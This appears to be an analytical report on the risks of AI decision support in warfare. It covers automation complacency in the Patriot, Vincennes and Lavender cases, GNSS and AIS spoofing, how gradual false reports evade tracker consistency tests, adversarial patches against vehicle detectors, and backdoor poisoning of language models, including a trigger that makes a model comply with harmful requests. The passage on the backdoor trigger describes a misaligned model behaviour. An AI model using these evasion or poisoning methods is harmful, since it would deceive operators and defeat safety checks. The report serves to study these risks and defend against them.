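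If 99 percent of recommendations are right and a reviewer checks 12 an hour, the reviewer will see a wrong one about once every eight hours. If the software improves to 99.9 percent, the average time between errors grows to about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The better system makes fewer errors, but its reviewer gets almost no practice at catching them. An adversary who can cause an error at a chosen moment will face someone who has approved a thousand good recommendations in a row.

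John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied this problem in air defence for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how attention fades when nothing unusual happens for a long time. People who have been monitoring a machine notice a fault later than people who have been doing the work themselves, and need longer to understand the situation before they can act. Over months, they may also lose the basic skills they need to take over. Simulators are of limited help because the situations that require a person to step in are extreme and therefore the hardest to rehearse.

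Hawley draws on older research and his own experience, and he doesn't give measurements for any of these effects. How quickly a targeting reviewer's attention declines, for example, remains a guess. His experience includes a case in which the effects contributed to people's deaths.

### Patriot, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

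The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, shows how little the battery's crew had to check the label against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted form of identification, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a neighbouring battery's radio to reach its headquarters and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models from around the world, though only Iraq's mattered.

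The computer had already used the lack of a transponder reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track, so the silence wasn't independent evidence, though it must have looked like confirmation.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought that the system would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004). In a way this is worse than negligence, since another crew with the same training would probably have done the same thing.

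Commanders responded by adding a human check. Batteries kept their launchers on standby, so a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a radar to report a nonexistent ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot. Hawley does not say how much time the director had to decide.

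Official summaries give a simpler account, that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If Hawley's fuller account is right, the operators may never have been shown the aircraft itself to identify. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and it does seem hard on someone whose order had an effect he did not intend.

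American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, though the true error rate was higher, since many of those flights presumably never came near a Patriot. When friendly objects vastly outnumber hostile ones, even very rare misclassifications can make up a large share of the alarms. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know that nearly one alarm in five may be a friend, which they can't learn from the error rate per flight.

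The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for the 2003 Iraq war. It called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It was at least as concerned about the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and about poor communication links between air-defence units. Even an operator with full authority and plenty of time would have struggled without reliable identification and good links to other units.

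Hawley puts more weight on people and organisations. In his 2007 report he traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the warnings didn't reach operator training. The Army's own board criticised that training as "rote drills", and an Army briefing found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). By 2017 Hawley thought that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules classify it differently. He also doubted that anyone knew what adequate training for the job would be.

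Hawley had warned of this danger before the events, in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. The Army has since added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training by much. Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in fiscal 2010 that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

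### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This probably overstates what Aegis did, since people on the ship had to interpret what it displayed. The US Navy's investigation is better known for the narrower finding that the system's data were largely correct and showed the airliner climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them.

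The two disasters don't support a simple rule about trusting machines. The Patriot crew would have done better to doubt its computer, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to read its computer more carefully. Both crews believed that an attack was under way and had very little time to find out otherwise. People who can override a machine can correct its errors, but they can also add their own. Which they do more often depends on how good they are at the task and what they expect to see.

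### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The Israeli military used software called Lavender in Gaza to search for suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender proposed as a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The military denied this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

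Kahn and colleagues lean towards the denial. In a footnote citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they call the reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. The footnote doesn't settle the matter, and neither the unnamed officers nor the military has offered records that an outsider could check.

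If the 20 seconds is accurate, one officer could clear 180 names an hour, and the check would have tested almost nothing, since most men are not fighters. The other account is not very reassuring either, because once a commander has ruled that a certain level of confidence is enough, much of the decision is already made. An officer who then reviews each name with no new information has little left to judge, however long the review takes. Both accounts could be true, because a commander who is satisfied with the threshold has little reason to require a long review.

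### The reply that software relieves overloaded people

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that people make many of their mistakes because they are overloaded, and that software that reduces their workload will improve their judgment. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, summarises this argument and quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, as saying that AI could improve the "quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed.

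The argument for limiting human control is strong in missile defence. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm human operators and that supervisors who interfere too much could make the defence worse. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war a substantial success, and none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage. Stricter human control also had a drawback. After Patriot shot down a US F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

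For planned strikes, whether software gives people more time to judge each target depends on the number of targets. In another invented example, 20 people each handle one target at a time, spending 30 minutes collecting data and five minutes judging the target. Together they get through about 34 targets an hour. If software takes over the collecting and the number of targets stays the same, they have 35 minutes to judge each one, seven times as long as before. If the number rises to 1,000 an hour, they have the 1.2 minutes from the earlier calculation, about a quarter of the original five. The software is the same in both cases, so it is wrong to claim that it always relieves people or always rushes them.

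Some of the work that software removes may also have been useful. An analyst who copies detections from one system to another by hand is slow, but might notice that two of them conflict. Hawley observed that automation in Patriot gave operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, which is not obviously a lighter burden. The software's advice can also add work, because someone has to catch its bad choices. Drinkall tested three general-purpose language models, all since superseded, in simulated conflicts, and each chose some civilian objects as targets.

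The aircraft survey offers a little evidence of how people act under strain. Participants changed their answers after the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one identifying feature could be completely hidden, than in the easier ones. The effect is modest, and relying on advice is sensible when you can see less. But it means that people relied on the software most when they were least able to tell whether it was wrong.

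A proper test of the reply would hide some wrong recommendations among the right ones, hold the number of targets per hour constant, and compare how many errors a busy team catches with and without the software. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared the speed and validity of plans, but their published results do not include this kind of error count.

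## False signals sent to sensors and navigation

A reviewer with the time and authority to refuse a strike still depends on the sensors behind the recommendation. An enemy can feed many of those sensors false information from a distance, without breaking into a computer. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a study for the Australian Defence College, argued that AI's main use in war would for some time be to "find and fool". In Layton's view, trained models are very good at picking objects out of a cluttered background but fairly easy to fool.

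### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming overpowers them with noise, so the receiver cannot determine its position or the time, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains. In spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position.

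Large ships must broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. The position comes from the ship's own satellite receiver. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, describe how a spoofed receiver passes its false position to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to every ship nearby. Someone can also falsify the message itself while the receiver works correctly. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still in port at Odesa. Aircraft broadcast similar messages with the same weakness. Jamming these messages makes a ship or aircraft disappear from the display, whereas false messages can show it in the wrong place or under the wrong name, or show one that does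 not exist.

Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A false echo that arrives at the wrong moment makes an object appear at the wrong distance, and each microsecond of error corresponds to 150 metres. Jamming a radar with noise hides real objects, but the operator can usually see the interference. A false echo is added to the screen as another ordinary-looking object.

Physical decoys, such as a dummy missile launcher or a cheap drone sent to draw fire, don't need a false signal. The sensor correctly detects a real object and its location, but software or a person misidentifies it. Checks on position and speed therefore do little to expose a decoy.

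### How a false report becomes a trusted track

The software that maintains a track predicts where the object should be next and compares each new report with the prediction. Engineers call the difference the innovation. In one dimension, let z be the measured position, ẑ the predicted position and S the variance that the software expects in the difference between them. The tracker accepts the report if

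d² = (z − ẑ)² / S ≤ γ

and rejects it otherwise. With the threshold γ set at 9, the tracker rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this discards about 0.3 percent of honest reports. When a report contains several measurements, d² becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of differences and S their expected covariance matrix, and the threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution.

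*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) treats the detection of false signals as a test between two hypotheses: that an attack has added no error to a report, or that it has added some. A report passes when the software lacks enough evidence of added error, which doesn't establish that there was none.

Suppose the expected standard deviation is 50 metres. A report 2 kilometres from the prediction scores 1,600, and the tracker rejects it. A false report only 40 metres off scores 0.64, so the tracker accepts it and moves its estimate partway towards it. The next prediction is then slightly wrong, and a slightly larger error will look normal. After many such steps the track can be kilometres out, although no single report looked odd. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) describes attacks on vehicles that work this way. Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar (2018), in *Strategies to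 Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter*, showed in proofs and simulations that false data can mislead the most common kind of tracking filter without setting off the chi-squared test. Their model assumes the attacker can alter the measurements directly, which is much harder to do against a moving aircraft than in theory.

The defender can add up small mismatches over time, since ordinary errors tend to cancel out while a steady push in one direction accumulates, but this delays detection. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier method that needed 15 seconds to notice a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres wrong. Another, designed for road vehicles with cheap motion sensors, needed three minutes, longer than the 160 seconds the warship in the opening example had in total. These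 methods protect a vehicle's own navigation, and detection times would differ for a ship's radar tracker, but there would be the same trade-off between catching small drifts and responding quickly.

The test also offers little protection against an object that is false from the beginning. A new object has no history, so the first report opens a tentative track and the next few confirm it if they are consistent with each other. An invented aircraft can pass as easily as a real one if it moves realistically.

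### Copies that look like confirmation

On 4 May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One of its three satellite receivers was giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. The same wrong position appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, which summarises the official Australian investigation. Anyone who checked the chart against the radar display would have found that they agreed. Nobody had attacked the ship, but GeoGarage (2026) warns that interference can corrupt the same instruments, and the autopilot, all at once.

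If three independent sensors each had a 5 percent chance of reporting an object that isn't there, all three would report one about once in 8,000 cases. If all three repeated the same original report, they would all be wrong once in 20 cases.

Sensor fusion can make this worse, because software that counts copies as separate evidence underestimates the error. Suppose three feeds repeat one false position with a standard deviation of 60 metres. The correct variance is 60² = 3,600, but software that treats the feeds as independent divides it by three and gets 1,200. An unaffected sensor with a standard deviation of 50 metres then reports the object 200 metres from the false position. With the correct variance, the tracker's score for the mismatch is 200² / (3,600 + 2,500), or about 6.6, and it accepts the new report. With the wrong variance, the score is 200² / (1,200 + 2,500), or about 10.8,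 and the tracker rejects the only report that could have corrected the position.

### What false tracks cost a defender

A false track can do harm even if nobody fires on a friend, because it can draw interceptors away from real missiles. Suppose a ship has eight interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and faces four incoming missiles. With two interceptors per missile, each missile gets through with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so on average 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 missiles get through. If four false tracks that look exactly like missiles are added, the weapon-assignment software described earlier would send one interceptor to each of the eight tracks, and the average rises to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The chance of stopping all four missiles drops from about 69 percent to 24 percent.

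If the crew can dismiss two of the false tracks, it has eight interceptors for six tracks that it can't tell apart. Each real missile then has a one-in-three chance of drawing a second interceptor, and the expected number of leakers falls to 4 × (2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.09) = 0.92. A stricter check may also dismiss a real missile. If the check removes every false track but wrongly dismisses each real missile with probability r, and the crew fires two interceptors at each missile it still believes in, the expected number of leakers is 4[r + (1 − r) × 0.09]. This stays below 1.2 as long as r is less than about 23 percent, which is a surprisingly wide margin. However, the calculation assumes that the ship has time for the check, and a captain would probably find it harder to justify not firing at a real missile than firing and missing.

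Decoys waste ammunition in the same way. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Both sides in that war also fly decoy drones among their armed ones. Ignoring a suspected decoy is risky because it may carry explosives too. After a Ukrainian drone hit a power station in Estonia in March 2026, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces said it had been carrying explosives and was "either an attack drone or a decoy drone", according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). If investigators at the crash site couldn't immediately tell which it was, a radar operator would have had little chance. The response can also cost far more than the drone. WTOP News reports that multimillion-dollar jets took off to meet about 20 Russian drones that flew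 into Poland in September 2025.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

The drone in Estonia was one of many that strayed in 2026, as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea from up to 1,000 kilometres away. Between 23 and 25 March, drones came down in all three Baltic states. By late November, 39 had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Six came down in Estonia, including one that a Romanian fighter shot down on 19 May.

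These numbers are small compared with the size of the campaign. Forsal.pl's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* cites a Finnish military estimate that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week of March. Even if Ukraine had launched no others all year, the 39 would be only 1.6 percent of the total. The count for Estonia may be somewhat low, since its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. On 24 August drone debris turned up in the south of the country, and nobody knows when it arrived.

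Officials disagree about why the drones strayed. ERR News' *EDF* reports that the Estonian Defence Forces thought on 31 March that Russia was diverting the drones by "various means". According to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia was deliberately redirecting them into the Baltic states, and Lithuania's foreign minister said much the same. Martin Herem, Estonia's defence minister, has been more careful, listing human error, technical faults and Russian air defences, whether electronic or kinetic, as possible causes.

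The night of 11 November shows why he might hesitate. At least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). Herem said in ERR News' *Defense minister* that several others reached the port of Ust-Luga, turned west and circled over the Gulf of Finland, and that some of those briefly entered Estonian airspace. One drone had crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it entered Estonia, and he later said that nobody could give a substantiated explanation of why it had gone off course.

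Russian interference probably explains many of these flights, but deliberate redirection is harder to believe. Throwing a drone off course is much easier than steering it to a chosen country, and most of the 39 spent only minutes in Estonian airspace, close to the Russian border. That looks more like a by-product of defending the ports. Ukraine also has an obvious reason to blame Russia for drones that land in allied countries.

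If spoofing did send some of the drones astray, it affected only the navigation of automated military vehicles, not a battle management system, since people had chosen the targets before launch.

### Ships near Hormuz and in the Red Sea

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region. It made some appear to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports this count, from the shipping intelligence firm Windward, and another from Lloyd's List Intelligence, which logged 1,735 events affecting 655 vessels up to 3 March. The two firms must be counting different things, since Windward found more affected ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence found in four. The problem lasted, and an expert told a British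 parliamentary hearing that interference had jammed 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

Most accounts blame Iran for the false signals. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence thought the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be responsible, since false signals can protect a coast from satellite-guided weapons. The merchant ships may not have been the intended targets.

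From 10 March, false AIS tracks showed ships off the Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking service MarineTraffic found that the apparent courses didn't match the headings the ships reported (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). A military system that took in AIS without such a check might have shown a column of ships heading for the strait. There is no public account of this happening, or of any commander acting on the false tracks.

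Raymaker and colleagues show that the problem is older than the 2026 war. They examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, using a version of the tracker's test. Their software flagged a ship if it appeared on land, travelled at more than 60 knots or was over 5 kilometres from its predicted position. It then looked for places where many ships showed these errors together, since a faulty transponder affects only one ship. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing, and detected persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war. An error of 1 kilometre is enough to put a ship on a reef, but the study would usually miss one that small because of the 5-kilometre limit, which keeps out false alarms.

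On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Sudan, and freeing it took more than five weeks. The evidence that spoofing was involved is fairly good. Raymaker and colleagues had found the same pattern of false positions at the same spot in January. The day before the grounding, a British naval office had received several reports of interference in the Red Sea, according to gCaptain. MSCIO (2025), the European Union's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean, recorded more on 22 May. But the attribution comes from tracking firms and researchers, not an official inquiry, and the ship's owner has not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

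It is also unclear how the false signals would have caused the accident. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* says that the ship seemed to the crew to jump hundreds of miles south, and that they became disoriented. A jump that large is hard to miss, so if this account is right, the crew probably knew that the position was wrong but couldn't establish the right one in time. The spoofing would then have had roughly the same effect as jamming.

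The evidence is much weaker for the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June 2025 during the earlier fighting between Iran and Israel. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* points to sustained interference before the collision. But according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), the Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships and did not link the collision to interference. The *Front Eagle*'s owner also called it a navigational incident. Lloyd's List places some of the interference on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. Lists of accidents "linked" to interference often include this collision, but the two may only have happened around the same time.

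The shipping cases show false signals misleading civilian receivers and perhaps crews. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 shows an enemy's false signal causing a battle management system to assign a weapon. Missiles were wasted on the wooden launchers, but the published account doesn't establish that software identified the launchers as targets. The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), a commentary in a series that Microsoft supports, claims that adversaries already generate false targets to overwhelm human operators, but gives no example. In the closest documented case, a Patriot battery in 2003 fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, because accidental interference had created a false track. Armed forces rarely publish such failures, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

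### Why other sensors help

Much of the spoofing in these wars has been crude. Windward reported position jumps of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025 (gCaptain gives this figure as an average, Inside GNSS as a maximum), which any tracker with a consistency test would reject at once. India Seatrade News quotes an expert who called the interference around the *MSC Antonia* "unsophisticated". A vehicle that rejects a false position still needs another way to find its true one.

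The best alternatives don't depend on satellites. Motion sensors can estimate the current position from the last reliable one, though their errors grow with time. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) describes a method that uses the strength of mobile-phone mast signals to estimate a vehicle's position, and raises an alarm if the satellite position is too far from that estimate. It needs masts within range, so it won't work over most of the ocean. A drone with a camera can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, which false satellite signals don't affect. This can fail in cloud, in darkness or over open water, and the drones attacking the Baltic ports flew mostly at night, some of them over the sea.

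Even so, many drones evidently reached their targets. The port of Primorsk, in an area where Russia was jamming and spoofing heavily, burned for more than two days in March and caught fire again in May. Ukraine doesn't say how its drones navigate, so the fires are evidence that interference has limits, but not that any particular remedy works.

Spoofed satellite signals can falsify the time as well as the position, and a camera can't supply the correct time. Sensor fusion needs accurate times to line up reports from different places. If one sensor's clock is two seconds wrong, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will appear 500 metres from where the other sensors put it, and the software may open a second track for the same aircraft.

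People can manage without satellites too, but more slowly. Maj. Gen. Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the British hearing that soldiers still train with maps and compasses, according to The National. Asked whether fighting that way would be efficient and effective, he said no, because some 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

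## Attacks on the trained models and on stored data

A battle management system can be wrong even when its sensors work perfectly. An image model labels sensor images according to the examples it learned from, and a database returns whatever someone last wrote in it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI is not vulnerable in fundamentally new ways compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference matters more once commanders depend on the software. The first claim seems right for databases, which intruders have been altering for decades. It is less obviously right for trained models, because a printed pattern might cause an error without anyone gaining access to a computer.

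### Adversarial examples

An image model takes a picture x, which is a list of brightness values, and returns a label f(x). Suppose it gives the correct label, y. An adversarial example is an altered picture x + d for which

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

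A toy model shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and reports a missile launcher if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers it by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, so a total of 1.5 becomes −0.5 and the model no longer reports a launcher. An attacker who only guessed at the weights would in effect be making random changes, which would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. Real models are far more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the method to work.

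This kind of change requires the attacker to alter the image file before the model processes it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that someone who is already inside the network could probably do worse things. They allow one exception: when one service collects the images and another processes them, an intruder could alter them in transit. Commercial satellite images might be handled this way.

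Most of the military interest is therefore in physical versions, in which the attacker puts a pattern on the object itself. The pattern can be conspicuous, because the limit is now the area it covers. But the attacker no longer controls the picture. The camera may be near or far, overhead or off to one side, in sun or shade, so the pattern p has to work across all of these. Researchers look for the p that minimises

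E_t [ s(t(x, p)) ],

where s is the model's confidence that the vehicle is there, t is a random combination of distance, angle, light and printing error, and E_t is the average over those combinations.

Distance is a particular problem because it destroys detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, consider a 2-metre decal on a vehicle's roof in an image where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The decal is about 36 pixels wide, and any detail smaller than a pixel disappears.

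A pattern is also less effective when it has to work from every view. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, and the attack succeeded in all 24. A single printable pattern meant for every vehicle and view succeeded in 10.

If the pattern makes the model mislabel a vehicle, the operator can look at the picture and may well notice something odd, but if it hides the vehicle from the model, no box appears on the screen and the operator has nothing to reject. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, argues that these attacks rarely fool people, so a person in or on the loop is a good defence wherever that person can see the evidence. He thinks the defence fails when AI filters intelligence before anyone sees it, and notes that software on the sensor may not keep the original image. Maven's models search far more imagery than analysts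 could, so a vehicle they miss will probably go unnoticed unless another sensor finds it.

### What happened when researchers tried it on vehicles

An optimised pattern added to a digital image can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy largely by covering part of the object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had full access to a detector and digitally added optimised patterns to the roofs of cars in aerial pictures. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects with labelling and locating them correctly, fell from 56 percent to 6 percent. A random pattern in the same place cut the score to 20 percent, so about 36 of the 50 lost points came from simply covering part of the car. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but this does not appear to fit their figures for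 the roof patch.

Shrestha and colleagues made the same comparison for four detectors and found that their pattern was at most 2.6 percentage points more successful than a control decal of the same size. The pattern was much more successful against some segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one of these, its success rate in simulation fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. The rate also fell from 29 percent when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead. Lighting affected success less. Military drones often fly much higher than 63 metres, although a long lens would restore some of the pattern's detail along with the vehicle's.

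They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The detector still found the car in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. The only success came in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. The 21 failures put the true success rate below 13.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1 percent, so the test doesn't show that the simulation was wrong. If the true rate were 12.1 percent and the pairs were independent, the chance of 21 failures would be about 7 percent. But the pairs show only seven separate poses, and if the decal's result were the same in every photograph of a pose, the chance would be about 40 percent.

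In the best-known failure, Hartnett and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up, as it drove around a desert property in California. The larger patterns had cut two detectors' scores almost to zero in digital tests, but the team could not find a single frame of the drone footage in which a printed pattern worked. They suspected that scale was the problem, since shrinking the digital pattern to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. They concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated".

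The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The team prepared only one of its patterns for changes of scale, so the test mostly shows that patterns designed for one distance fail at another. The detectors were also trained with limited resources and were not state of the art, as Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge.

Other researchers report success, generally in easier conditions. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), every physical test sample evaded the detector, but there were few samples, and the test used a projector and 3D-printed scenes. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used a driving simulator and 1:24 scale models. Woo and Lee report that with real cars, the detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its usual level. These are probably not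 new measurements, since their table credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean that the detector misses the car. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns someone could practically apply to a vehicle were less effective than unconstrained ones.

Hiding is also harder than causing a false alarm. Suppose a pattern works in 30 percent of looks and the system gets three independent looks at the vehicle. The pattern hides it in all three only 2.7 percent of the time. A pattern that creates a false target at the same rate would produce at least one false alarm 66 percent of the time. (Looks at the same pattern are not really independent, which helps the vehicle that is trying to hide.)

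### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

To poison a model's training data, an attacker must control some of the examples the model learns from, before or during training. An enemy may not need to break into the system to do this. For example, the harmless drone swarms that Cruz and colleagues imagined would poison a system's data from outside.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. To plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, an attacker adds examples that always pair an unusual marking or phrase with the answer the attacker wants. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict that pairing. The training permanently changes the model's weights, but the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The operator sees good test scores and a long record of sound recommendations before the trigger appears and the model makes a confident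 mistake.

An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

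The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked almost equally well on them. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 percent, which would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. Part of the reason may be that the extra clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

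This result falls well short of showing that an attacker could poison a targeting system. Gibberish is about the easiest malfunction to notice. Souly and colleagues also tested triggers that would be more useful to an attacker, including one that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But they did not try to make a model misjudge a target, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. They also assumed that the poisoned documents reach the training set, whereas a developer might filter them out. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger.

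Putting a language model on a classified network doesn't remove a backdoor it learned from public text. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into the model's input, but intelligence systems make this easier because they exist partly to collect what the enemy writes.

### False instructions in text

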